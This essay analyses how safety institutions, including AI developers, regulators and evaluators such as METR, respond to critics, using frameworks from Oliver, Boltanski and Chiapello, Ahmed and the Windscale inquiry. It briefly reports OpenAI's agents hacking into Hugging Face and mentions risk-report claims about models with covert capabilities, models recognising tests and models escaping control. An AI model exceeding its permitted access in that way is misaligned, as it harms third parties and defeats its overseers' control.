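# How safety institutions respond to criticism: absorption, co-optation and self-description

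## Safety institutions, their critics and the range of possible responses

A safety institution is a body that makes, judges or enforces claims that a hazardous technology is safe enough. Examples include a company that runs a chemical plant, a regulator that licenses reactors and an organisation that tests AI models. These institutions attract criticism from experts, campaigners, neighbours, employees and, after accidents, investigators. Sometimes they change what they do, sometimes they give reasons for not changing, and sometimes they acknowledge the criticism without doing either.

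A small example comes from 2026. In February, Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, reported a "very low" risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. In May, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do and reviews developers' risk assessments, wrote that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to establish that conclusion (METR, 2026). METR still accepted the conclusion, based on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a risky field of research.

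Most of the objections in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concern a survey of 16 employees, which was the main basis for Anthropic's case. Employees judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so people who put the chance at 1% and at 49% chose the same answer. Five employees first chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question.

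Some seven weeks of review had one visible result, an expected correction to the count that concerned one respondent. METR expected Anthropic to make this correction and prepared a second version of its review without that objection. It kept its objections to the answer options, the wording and the sample size, since only a new survey could address them. The headline conclusion also stayed, which METR thought was right.

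It helps to split an objection into three parts: the thing criticised, the reason, and the change the critic wants. METR criticised the survey because its answers could not separate a small risk from a large one, and asked for an option such as "below 1%". Anyone can check whether the next survey includes that option, whereas a complaint that a company is reckless names no change to check for.

### Institutions and critics

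The operator or developer, which runs the plant or builds the machine, usually makes the original safety claim. It has the most information and also the most money at stake. A regulator judges the claim and has the legal power to withhold permission. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new airliners, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses American power reactors. An independent evaluator can judge the claim and publish its judgement but cannot forbid anything.

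AI developers do much of their own safety assessment. Most companies have called for outside assessment, but much of the testing was still done in-house in November 2026, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before staff can use a research model and another before its public release. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. All of these reviewers are part of OpenAI's own structure. METR is partly independent of the developers. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI supply the access and tokens (metered use of their models) it uses. An organisation can also be both a critic and a target of criticism, as METR was the critic in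 May and by November outside researchers were criticising its findings.

Critics differ in how much they can find out about an institution and in what they can do about it. Outside experts may know the methods as well as the institution does, but they depend on what it shows them. Campaigners try to change public opinion. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety led the release of the MisAnthropic Statement, a declaration about the risks the company takes. *AISN #86*, an issue of the Center's own newsletter, reports that more than 1,000 people have signed it, including Nobel laureates (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The people affected, such as those who live beside a plant or fly in the aircraft, carry the risk without having had much say in it, and often can object only through courts and elections.

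Staff see far more than outsiders do and are easier to silence. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have raised concerns that their most advanced internal models could become too capable to release safely, according to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, which relays reporting by the news site Axios. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, an openly partisan piece, Wiblin writes that the reasons the researchers say they were given were probably pretexts. OpenAI referred to a breach of trust but did not specify it. Anthropic (2026) says that in February it expanded its internal channels for reporting breaches of its safety policy, under a policy that also covers retaliation.

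Accident investigators arrive late but often have the best evidence. The US National Transportation Safety Board can examine wreckage and records, but it can only recommend changes. METR took on a similar job after OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and it published its findings on 26 August. OpenAI was already rewriting its safety rules by then, as Constantin (2026) had reported on 18 August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company was responding to the breach and to a new model that was nearing a critical threshold for hacking ability.

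### Why outsiders depend on credibility

Few of these critics can test a safety claim for themselves, partly because disasters are so rare that a clean record proves little. After *n* independent trials without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show from experience alone that a type of reactor melts down less than once in 10,000 years of operation, its operators would need some 30,000 reactor-years without a meltdown. An AI developer that replaces its leading model every few months never builds up such a record. Institutions therefore base their safety claims on design, tests and analysis, and they hold most of that evidence themselves.

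The dispute over METR's study of Anthropic in November 2026 shows how redactions limit outside critics. METR spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that the published test scores fit a speed-up of only 1.4 times, if one allows for a one-off jump from an unusually large training run. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were not METR's main reason, only the part of the analysis that Anthropic had not redacted. Ord may well be right about the scores, but outsiders cannot tell how much that matters. METR concedes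 that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Readers in that position instead ask who saw the evidence, who paid those people, and whether they have published unwelcome findings before. An institution that needs the public's trust therefore has reason both to take criticism seriously and to appear to do so.

### Frameworks, risk reports and external evaluation

An AI safety framework is a developer's own policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. A current example is Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. It lists dangerous capabilities and, for each, the precautions Anthropic plans to take and those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic does not bind itself to the industry-wide precautions, arguing that if one company paused alone, less careful rivals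 would set the pace. Some thresholds are fairly exact. AI research counts as automated if the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if more computing power and better algorithms normally bring a ninefold gain in a year, a doubled year brings an 81-fold gain.

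A risk report is a developer's published argument about how much risk its models pose. In the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the section on misalignment (models acting on aims their makers did not intend) rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes. The numbering lets critics challenge one claim at a time. But *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from AI governance researchers at GovAI, notes that such reports add transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting.

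In an external evaluation, people from outside a company test its models or review its argument. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covers one section of the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of less than a factor of 2, and Rodriguez writes that METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures. She adds that Anthropic has since stated in its share-sale filing that it has crossed its own threshold, based on the current pace and the models it expects next. Either METR's review or the newer models may have prompted that admission, and the order of events does not show which.

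The terms of such reviews matter as much as their findings. In the spring, Anthropic had the power to veto METR's review but did not use it, and METR said it hoped that power would be removed. For the November review, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* describes a further arrangement, in which six METR employees work as embedded evaluators with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk team. Under this arrangement, Anthropic cannot block publication, as METR had hoped, and may ask for redactions only in categories fixed in advance.

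### Oliver's five strategies

The standard vocabulary for how organisations respond to outside pressure comes from a management research paper, Christine Oliver's *Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes* (1991). Earlier theorists had mostly described organisations as conforming to laws, professional norms and public expectations. Oliver argued that organisations choose how to respond, and she ordered the options from most passive to most resistant: acquiesce, compromise, avoid, defy and manipulate. She expected organisations to acquiesce more when conforming brings legitimacy or profit, and to resist more when several groups make conflicting demands or when the organisation depends little on those pressing it.

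An institution acquiesces when it makes the change it is being pressed to make. After Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in February 2026, readers pointed out that its phrase about compressing two years of AI progress into one could refer to either AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic rewrote the definition so that it could refer only to capabilities. The company called the edit minor, but it settled what anyone would have to measure to say that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

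Compromise gives the critics part of what they want. Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal AI bill. On Wiblin's reading, it would have overridden much state law and let the government halt the training of a model only through one cabinet secretary and one court. After a public outcry, the company promised to rewrite the part on state law. Wiblin objects that the changes would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but not halt a model themselves.

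Avoidance covers concealment and keeping inspectors at a distance. Anthropic's redactions to the November study could belong here. They could equally be what they look like, a company protecting its commercial secrets, and Anthropic had let METR see more than METR expected. Oliver's category depends on why something was concealed, which readers cannot tell from a redacted page.

Defiance means openly rejecting criticism, as when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that he disagreed with the thrust of Calvin's criticism. This response was milder than the word "defiance" suggests. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi, who is often critical of the company, was delighted that Amodei had replied at length and with substance.

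Organisations that manipulate try to change the pressure itself, or the people who exert it. One of Oliver's tactics of this kind is co-optation, bringing critics inside to avert a threat. Another is influencing the standards by which others will judge the organisation. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the body through which American brokerages regulate themselves. Such a body might well raise standards, but it would also let the companies help set the tests for their own models. If they used it to bend oversight towards their own interests, the result would be regulatory capture.

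Oliver classified strategies by how strongly an organisation resists a demand, without considering whether the demand is sound. She didn't need to, because she wanted to explain when organisations conform, but the omission is serious when the demand concerns a safety claim. If all sixteen employees had answered Anthropic's survey question, and Anthropic had refused METR's correction for that reason, the refusal would have been right but would still count as defiance. Removing a useful safeguard to satisfy a mistaken demand would count as acquiescence.

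The scheme also fails to distinguish a reasoned refusal from an indifferent one. To separate them, we can ask whether the institution changed what was criticised and, if not, whether it gave a reason that bears on the objection. A change is an accommodation, and a refusal with such a reason is a rebuttal. If the institution acknowledges the objection but does neither, the response is absorption. That is a serious charge, and a critic who makes it needs the original objection, the institution's reply, and a later version of whatever was criticised. For METR's complaint about the answer options, that later version would be Anthropic's next staff survey.

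## Absorption: acknowledging an objection without answering it

Absorption occurs when an institution acknowledges an objection, often in altered terms, but neither acts on it nor answers it. It does not depend on anyone's intentions. A manager who means to act but never does absorbs a criticism just as much as one who hopes everyone will forget it, and outsiders can rarely tell the two apart.

People easily confuse absorption with accommodation because both tend to begin with an acknowledgement such as "you have a point", but only accommodation changes the thing criticised. Absorption also differs from rebuttal and plain refusal. A rebuttal gives a relevant reason, though not necessarily a good one. If an operator defends a valve with a faulty calculation, the critic can find the fault and the argument moves on. An institution that plainly refuses gives no reason and does not pretend to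 agree, so everybody knows that the dispute is still open. When an institution absorbs an objection, however, many people will believe that somebody has dealt with it.

### Four questions to ask of a reply

1. Does the institution restate the objection faithfully, so that the critic would recognise it?
2. Does it make the change, or give a reason against the change that bears on the objection?
3. If it promises to act later, does the promise include a date and a result that an outsider could check?
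4. After a stated interval, has the thing criticised changed?

An institution that gives a relevant reason for rejecting an objection has offered a rebuttal and does not need to promise anything. Dates and later checks matter when the institution agrees with the critic but has not yet acted. Asking whether the reply restates the objection accurately helps identify replies to an easier objection that nobody made.

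Suppose a power plant stands on an estuary. Its backup pumps, which cool the fuel if the main supply fails, sit 4 metres above sea level, and the operator estimated in its own study that the worst credible flood would reach 5.5 metres. A critic points this out and asks the operator to raise the pumps above 6 metres.

The operator could agree that a flood would submerge the pumps, and promise to move them to a platform at 7 metres by 30 June next year and keep mobile pumps on high ground until then. If an inspector finds the pumps on the platform in July, the operator has accommodated the objection.

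The institution could instead accept the critic's figures but reply that the pumps stand in a watertight room, whose doors and cable seals its engineers have tested under 3 metres of water. The worst flood would rise only 1.5 metres above the floor, so the pumps would keep running. This reply is a rebuttal, and the critic can now ask whether the engineers also tested the ventilation duct.

Or the operator could say only that it has no plans to move the pumps, which is a plain refusal.

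Finally, the operator might thank the critic, call flood resilience a priority and announce a review of its flood strategy. Two years later the strategy has a new chapter and the pumps are still at 4 metres. The operator has absorbed the objection by turning "the pumps are below flood level" into "flood resilience", which it can claim to improve in many ways without raising the pumps.

| The operator's reply | Faithful restatement? | Change or relevant reason? | Dated, checkable promise? | Pumps higher after two years? | Response |
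|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We will move them by 30 June" | Yes | Change | Yes | Yes | Accommodation |
| "The room is watertight" | Yes | Reason | Not needed | No | Rebuttal |
| "We have no plans to move them" | No | Neither | No | No | Plain refusal |
| "Flood resilience is a priority" | No | Neither | No | No | Absorption |

The answers to all four questions are the same for plain refusal and absorption. The only difference is that in absorption the institution acknowledges the objection, which also makes absorption harder to notice.

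The verdicts depend on when the response is judged. If June passes without any work or explanation, the promise to move the pumps becomes absorption. If a contractor raises the pumps a year after the vague reply about resilience, the operator has accommodated the critic without saying so. Critics therefore do best to say in advance how long they will wait, and to base that on how much work the change requires. Raising a set of pumps may take two years, whereas adding an answer option to a staff survey, as METR wanted Anthropic to do, takes an afternoon.

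### What French employers took from their critics

The French sociologists Boltanski and Chiapello (2002) give an influential account of how criticism loses its force. In *The New Spirit of Capitalism*, a summary of their longer book, they ask why French employers faced strikes and revolt in the decade after 1968 but hardly any resistance between 1985 and 1995. Their answer distinguishes two traditions of criticism, both of which were strong in 1968. The social critique, which came mainly from the labour movement, attacks inequality, poverty and exploitation. The artistic critique, which began among small groups of artists and intellectuals, attacks oppression and standardisation and calls for autonomy and authenticity.

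Until about 1973, employers rejected the demands for autonomy and negotiated with the unions over pay and security. The lowest wages rose, pay gaps narrowed and national agreements strengthened job security. But the unrest continued, and profits fell after the first oil crisis. From about 1975, employers began to grant autonomy instead, through self-managing teams and flexible hours. They also broke up large companies into networks of small units, subcontractors and temporary workers. Many of the artistic critics were satisfied. The unions had organized themselves around the large integrated firm, and they no longer knew where to apply pressure. Inequality grew and jobs became less secure.

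Boltanski and Chiapello traced the change in managers' thinking by comparing about 50 French management texts from 1959 to 1969 with about 50 from 1989 to 1994, some 500 pages in each set. They sorted the vocabulary by the kind of worth it appeals to, such as efficiency, creativity or the collective good, and counted the words in each category. Words related to networks and projects rose from 1,114 to 3,996, and words related to inspiration from 774 to 1,366. Civic vocabulary fell from 1,216 to 793. The language of industrial efficiency was the most common in both periods, but its lead had shrunk considerably by the 1990s.

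The counts are good evidence that managers came to write more like the artistic critics, but weaker evidence that the critics caused the change. Firms might have reorganised simply to restore their profits, and consultants might then have borrowed the language of 1968 to make the result attractive. Budgen notes in *A New Spirit of Capitalism*, his review of the book, that Boltanski and Chiapello accept the crisis of profitability as part of the explanation. Practice also lagged behind the texts. Boltanski and Chiapello themselves estimate that the methods the newer texts praise affected around 20% of French establishments, although these included the largest.

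By the four questions, much of this was accommodation rather than absorption, because employees asked for autonomy and many of them got some. The other objection, about inequality and insecurity, went unanswered, and Boltanski and Chiapello explain that separately. People who run an accepted procedure, such as an examination or a pay negotiation, can show that a criticism of it is wrong, or they can tighten the procedure, as when examiners remove candidates' names from the scripts. They can also avoid the criticism by moving to where the procedure does not apply. A company that would rather not share more of its revenue with its workers can relocate to a region with weak labour law, which leaves its critics arguing about an arrangement that matters less every year.

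They also think the criticism that employers took up can constrain those employers. Once employers justify themselves by a standard of fairness, other people can hold them to it, and the standard limits which profits count as legitimate.

### Doubts about institutions at the Windscale inquiry

In 1977, a British judge, Mr Justice Parker, spent 100 days hearing evidence on a proposal to build a plant for reprocessing spent nuclear fuel at Windscale in Cumbria. In *Science and Law as Conflict-Resolving Institutions*, Wynne (1983) describes how Parker turned objectors' doubts about the authorities into questions that could be settled with a measuring instrument.

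The objectors argued that nobody had proper control over the site's radioactive discharges. To support this, they asked a government scientist about research at Ravenglass, an estuary near the discharge pipe, and whether anyone had ever made certain measurements there. Nobody had. Parker adjourned the inquiry. He took the objectors to be alleging that the air at Ravenglass was unsafe and ordered immediate measurements, which astonished even the government's and the industry's scientists. The readings were well below the official limits, and the objectors were then accused of scaremongering.

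The objectors had complained that the authorities had done too little monitoring and were about to oversee a much larger operation. Low readings are slightly relevant to this, since they suggest that poor monitoring had not yet let much harm through. But Parker had answered a different and easier objection, because low readings cannot show that the authorities would have checked if the objectors had not asked, or that they would notice a problem in ten years.

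Parker responded similarly to a complaint about how the system was organised. The controlling bodies employed many former nuclear industry staff, faced few independent researchers who could contradict them, and did not set their standards in the open. Objectors argued that such bodies would tend to read ambiguous evidence in the industry's favour. Parker replied that he did not doubt the integrity of the people involved. But hardly anyone had questioned their integrity, according to Wynne, and honest people can reach slanted conclusions if they all come from the same industry and nobody checks their work. Wynne attributes the misunderstanding to legal habits of thought. Courts separate fact from opinion and look for individual fault, so a judge will tend to hear a claim of structural bias as an accusation of dishonesty. On this explanation, Parker need not have been acting in bad faith. *Rationality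 and Ritual*, Wynne's book about the inquiry, extends the criticism to such judicial procedures in general.

Wynne had played a prominent part at the inquiry for an organisation called Network for Nuclear Concern, as Greenhalgh points out in *After Parker*. Greenhalgh was a former director of the British Nuclear Forum, an industry association, so he was not neutral either. He considered the measurements one of the inquiry's successes, and in some cases he was clearly right. One objector suggested that lakes supplying Manchester with water contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Parker had samples taken, and the amount was too small to detect. Even if the water had contained tritium at the detection limit, a person would have had to drink at least 10,000 litres a day to reach the international dose limit. The objection was about contamination, so the measurement was a proper rebuttal.

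Greenhalgh also shows that the objectors had plenty of time to speak. They took up 40 of the 100 days and called 84 witnesses, while the company behind the plant took 30 days and called 17. Before the verdict, counsel for Friends of the Earth thanked the tribunal for its patience and accepted its complete integrity. After Parker recommended the plant, the organisation accused him of "a marked asymmetry of judgement". Seventeen of the objectors' witnesses wrote to *The Times* that he had misunderstood, misrepresented, distorted or ignored their evidence.

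Greenhalgh defends Parker by arguing that an inspector has to prefer one side's evidence and explain why, and that Parker never set out to summarise everybody's views. This fairly answers people who complain about how much weight their evidence got. It does not answer the complaint about Ravenglass, where Parker weighed a claim the objectors had not made.

Greenhalgh thought that disputes about values belonged in Parliament, where MPs backed the plant by 224 votes to 80. Sending an objection to another body can be a proper response if that body takes it up. His examples of what ministers dealt with in the debates concern the spread of nuclear weapons, and he gives no sign that anyone there discussed how the monitoring was organised.

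### Admissions that change nothing

At Windscale, the objection had changed before anyone answered it. By contrast, in *The Nonperformativity of Antiracism*, Ahmed (2006) studied British universities that acknowledged a criticism more or less in the critics' own words. An official report in 1999 on the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a young black man, called the police institutionally racist. A law passed the following year required public bodies, including universities, to write race-equality policies. Ahmed examined these policies and interviewed diversity and personnel staff at ten universities.

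Ahmed starts from the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a performative, an utterance that carries out the action it names. Saying "I promise" in the right circumstances, for example, makes a promise. Austin called a performative "unhappy" when it goes wrong, as when someone apologises insincerely. Ahmed's "nonperformative" is an utterance that works because it does not bring about what it names. "We are committed to equality" reads like a promise, so people behave as if something had already happened. Admissions can have the same effect. The 1999 report had defined institutional racism as largely unwitting, so a university that can see its own racism seems most of the way to overcoming it. Ahmed had already argued in *Declarations of Whiteness* (2004) that people take admissions of bad practice as signs of good practice.

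This happened to her own work. She helped to write her university's race-equality policy, and her team deliberately included an account of racism and inequality at the university. The Equality Challenge Unit, which advised universities on equality, praised the policy. The vice-chancellor then congratulated the staff on how well the university had done, and the policy's account of these problems became evidence that the university was good at dealing with them.

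*How Not to Do Things with Words* (Ahmed, 2016) provides the most useful case for testing the idea. One university required three people on every panel to have had diversity training. Its equality committee decided that all internal panel members should have it. The head of human resources thought that the university could not afford this, and the governing council heard that the committee was content with three. An outside member of the committee objected furiously that the minutes were wrong, and the council then decided that everybody should have the training. In later meetings, people kept saying that three was enough. When the diversity officer offered to show them the council's minutes, they looked at her as if she had said something stupid. She told Ahmed that sometimes "you just give up".

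The university understood the objection, accepted it and recorded a decision that anyone could check. Only the last of the four questions, whether the practice had changed, reveals a problem. Cost might have been a good reason to train three people instead of all of them, but nobody gave the council that reason. The case is also an example of decoupling, a lasting gap between an organisation's policy and its practice.

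Ahmed's interviews are good evidence that universities can admit a fault and leave it in place, and that staff may treat a written policy as the end of the matter. Her larger claim, that admitting a fault helps keep it in place, is harder to establish, because she has no comparison group of universities that admitted nothing, and those might have changed even less. She also reports that empty commitments can be useful to diversity officers, because once one is on record, "we can show they are not doing what they are saying".

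### Criticisms that people keep to themselves

The objectors at Windscale and the diversity officer stated their objections, but many employees never state theirs. Researchers had suspected for some time that ethics checklists and principles might contribute to this. A list gives staff permission to raise the concerns on it, but may make every other concern seem illegitimate. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) examined what gives people in AI teams a "license to critique", the sense that they may raise a concern at all.

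The researchers recruited 16 people from four existing teams. Two teams came from an American technology multinational, one came from a European streaming company, and the fourth was a collective of activists who campaign about policing and prison technology. Companies rarely let researchers sit in on real discussions of AI ethics, so each team spent an hour and a half playing a card game called *What Could Go Wrong?*. Players match a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, with a user or an event, such as "blind user" or "locusts", and discuss what might happen. The researchers then interviewed all but one of the players about how the game differed from their usual discussions.

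The company employees described limits that were mostly called "scope". Calling a concern out of scope allows a team to set it aside without rebutting it. One employee said that when someone raised the climate impact of large language models in a large meeting, colleagues replied only that they had been told to use the models. Engineers dismissed some harms as edge cases. Discussions moved quickly towards technical fixes, which favoured harms that a team could measure. Some people left ethics to a specialist committee.

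Rank also mattered. Several participants spoke more freely because their managers were absent, and a woman without an engineering background doubted her own judgement when an engineer with 20 years' experience seemed to be wrong. But members of one team that played with its manager present said they did not hold back.

People talked more freely during the game because nothing would follow from what they said. One man told his colleagues for the first time that a robot he had once worked on had killed its operator. A participant with experience of ethics training had seen employees become defensive as soon as the discussion turned to their own projects. Widder and colleagues conclude that such games are unlikely to change products, though they may help critics within a company find one another.

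The evidence on ethics tools themselves is thin. Widder and colleagues relied on remarks from interviews and did not compare teams that used a checklist with teams that did not. One employee said that her company's internal tools focused on narrow questions for developers, such as whether a system uses protected demographic data, more than on the system's effects on society. Earlier research they cite suggests that a checklist can also help individual employees by making it respectable to raise a fairness problem. Both effects could easily occur at once, for different concerns. The sample was small, all the teams already had a habit of discussing ethics, and many others had been reluctant to take part, so the study cannot show how common any of this is.

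Some limits on scope are also reasonable. Engineers reviewing a pump cannot settle national energy policy, but it is fair to ask whether anyone with authority takes up the issues they leave out. The four questions need an objection to start from, so they cannot detect objections that nobody raises. An institution with no unanswered criticisms on file may be good at answering them, or its staff may have learned not to raise certain objections.

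### The charge, premise by premise

Someone who accuses an institution of absorption usually has an argument like this in mind:

1. The objection was sound.
2. The institution acknowledged it.
3. The practice did not change.
4. The institution gave no relevant reason for leaving the practice as it was.

Therefore the institution absorbed the objection and deserves blame for it.

**Was the objection sound?** The critic may be wrong, as the objector was about Manchester's water. An institution that thanks such a critic and does nothing has still absorbed the objection, but its only failing is not explaining why the critic is wrong, which is much less serious than leaving a real hazard in place. Critics sometimes skip this question by treating an acknowledgement such as "Thank you for raising this" as an admission that they are right, though it concedes nothing of the kind.

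**Did the institution acknowledge it?** A polite letter from a press office does not show that any engineer has read the complaint. Even when someone with authority replies, the critic should compare the reply with the objection, since the reply may address something else, as at Ravenglass. A reply that restates the objection is not always evasive, though. An operator investigating the complaint about the pumps might find that the real weak point is the fuel tank for the pumps' engines. Telling the critic so and moving the tank would be a better response than the one the critic asked for.

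**Did nothing change?** Large changes take time, so a critic who checks after three months is likely to mistake delay for absorption. The critic can look for temporary precautions, like the mobile pumps on high ground, because an operator who believes in the danger has a reason to take some at once. The operator may also remove the hazard in a way the critic didn't propose. A flood wall 6.5 metres high would protect the pumps without moving them. The critic would have done better to ask for pumps that keep running in a 5.5-metre flood and to leave the method open.

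Partial acceptance can also be right. Suppose the plant has four pumps, any one of which can cool the fuel, and a critic wants all four raised. The operator raises two and explains that this leaves a spare even in the worst flood. It has accommodated half of the request and rebutted the other half. A critic who still wants all four raised has to argue that one spare isn't enough. If the operator instead raises two because the money ran out, and calls the job finished, it has absorbed the rest of the objection.

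**Was there no relevant reason?** This premise is the hardest to establish because it requires proving a negative. The reason may be in a technical annex that the critic has not seen, so the critic should ask for it in writing before claiming that none exists. It may also be secret, for instance because publishing it would show saboteurs where to strike. Outsiders cannot judge a secret reason, but an inspector with access could at least confirm that it exists and is relevant to the objection.

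Whether a reply is relevant depends on what the critic said. "We comply with the regulations" is relevant if the critic claimed that the plant was breaking them, but not if the critic thinks they assume too low a flood level. Cost can also be a relevant reason for refusing a change, if the operator weighs it against the risk that the change would remove.

If all four premises hold, the critic has shown that the institution failed to answer a good objection. To show that the acknowledgement was a tactic to keep critics quiet, the critic also needs evidence of intent, such as internal messages.

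### When any reply confirms the charge

Some critics would fault an institution whatever it did, calling it defiant if it refused and saying it was absorbing its critics if it conceded. There are traces of this in Ahmed, who argues that a university that admits to racism hides it by admitting it. When Royal Holloway, a college of the University of London, denied Korean students' complaints of racism and said that it prided itself on its pastoral care, she took this too as a refusal to hear. She may well be right in each case, but together the two readings leave a university with nothing it could say in its own favour.

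Looking at what an institution does, as well as what it says, can show whether it has answered an objection or only acknowledged it. For the panels, training every member would clearly have counted as a success for the criticism. Boltanski and Chiapello also accept that criticism can succeed, since they treat the wage rises and job security that the French unions won before 1973 as real gains.

A little probability shows what is wrong with counting every reply as confirmation. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the institution does not take its critics seriously, and suppose that it will either concede or refuse. A critic's belief in *H* before the reply must then equal

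P(*H*) = P(*H* | concedes) × P(concedes) + P(*H* | refuses) × P(refuses).

This is a weighted average, so the critic's suspicion cannot rise after both a concession and a refusal. If the critic starts at 60%, thinks the two replies equally likely, and would go up to 90% after a concession, then a refusal has to bring the critic down to 30%. A critic whose suspicion would rise either way has made a mistake or had already decided before the reply.

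People can still reasonably distrust a concession, for example when the institution has already broken three promises. A vague concession may even count against the institution, as long as some other reply, such as a promise with a deadline or a good counter-argument, would have counted in its favour.

Institutions and their defenders make the same mistake in reverse. In the Commons debate on Windscale that Greenhalgh reports, the MP Arthur Palmer said that the opponents of nuclear power had lost on the facts and were now attacking the fairness of the inquiry. He suspected that they would have praised Parker's judgement had he decided the other way. He may have been right about some of them, but the same reasoning could be used to dismiss every complaint a losing side makes about procedure, including the accurate ones. The adjournment over Ravenglass took place during the hearings, before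 either side had lost.

An unfalsifiable charge hurts the critics themselves mainly by removing an institution's reason to concede. Suppose that moving the pumps would cost £20 million, and the operator values the lower risk of flood damage at £15 million and an end to the public dispute at £8 million. The total benefit is £23 million, so it moves the pumps. But if it expects the critics to call the move a public relations exercise and carry on as before, it no longer counts the £8 million, and the remaining £15 million doesn't justify the move. This kind of criticism doesn't prevent changes that an institution would make for its own sake or because a regulator orders them, only those that depended on the critics.

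Critics who are too easily satisfied create the opposite problem. If they drop their objection after a warm statement about flood resilience, the operator gets its £8 million without doing anything more. A critic can avoid both problems by announcing in advance what result would settle the dispute, and by what date, and then publicly acknowledging that result when it happens.

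## Replies by Anthropic and OpenAI to named critics in October 2026

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic's head of federal affairs answered the critics on 18 October, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long defence of the company's record on 21 October. That same month, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to the company's oversight bodies. These exchanges are detailed enough to examine using the four questions.

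### The draft bill and Anthony Cimino's reply

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court in Washington for an order. No other federal agency could halt a model's development, release or internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

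Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) objected that, under the draft, outside evaluators would need no licence and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal policy organisation, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

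Hashim also objected to the court procedure. The judge would owe no deference to Commerce or to the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the judge would not be required to consider the harm of not issuing one. State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model over catastrophic risks either.

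Hashim praises the draft's provisions on companies' security and says it had ways of handling models that escape containment or automate AI research. Bullock at first called it "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill", in remarks reproduced in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He thought it weaker than FRONTIER on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns, but could see why someone who took safety seriously might limit those powers if they did not trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. Anthropic had grounds for such distrust. *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in February the Pentagon had threatened to put the company on what was effectively a government blacklist.

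Anthropic initially stood by its draft AI safety bill. A spokesperson told Politico that it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). On 18 October, Anthony Cimino, the head of federal affairs, described it more modestly as a translation of Anthropic's ideas into legal language that left out some of what the company wanted. He grouped the criticism into four points and answered each in a post that thezvi quotes at length.

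Cimino said that Congress should override state law on AI safety only in return for a very strong federal standard, and even then only narrowly. He called the draft's wording "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's capacity to shut down a model. He also gave a political reason for overriding some state law, saying that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass a bill that doesn't limit regulation anywhere.

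This was his firmest promise to change the text, and anyone with both versions could check whether he kept it. But he gave no date, and Anthropic had circulated the first version privately, so the public might never see the second. He also answered a narrower complaint than Calvin's. Calvin worried that courts would find it harder to block a model than they do under existing law. Wiblin's objection that states still could not halt a model also applies here.

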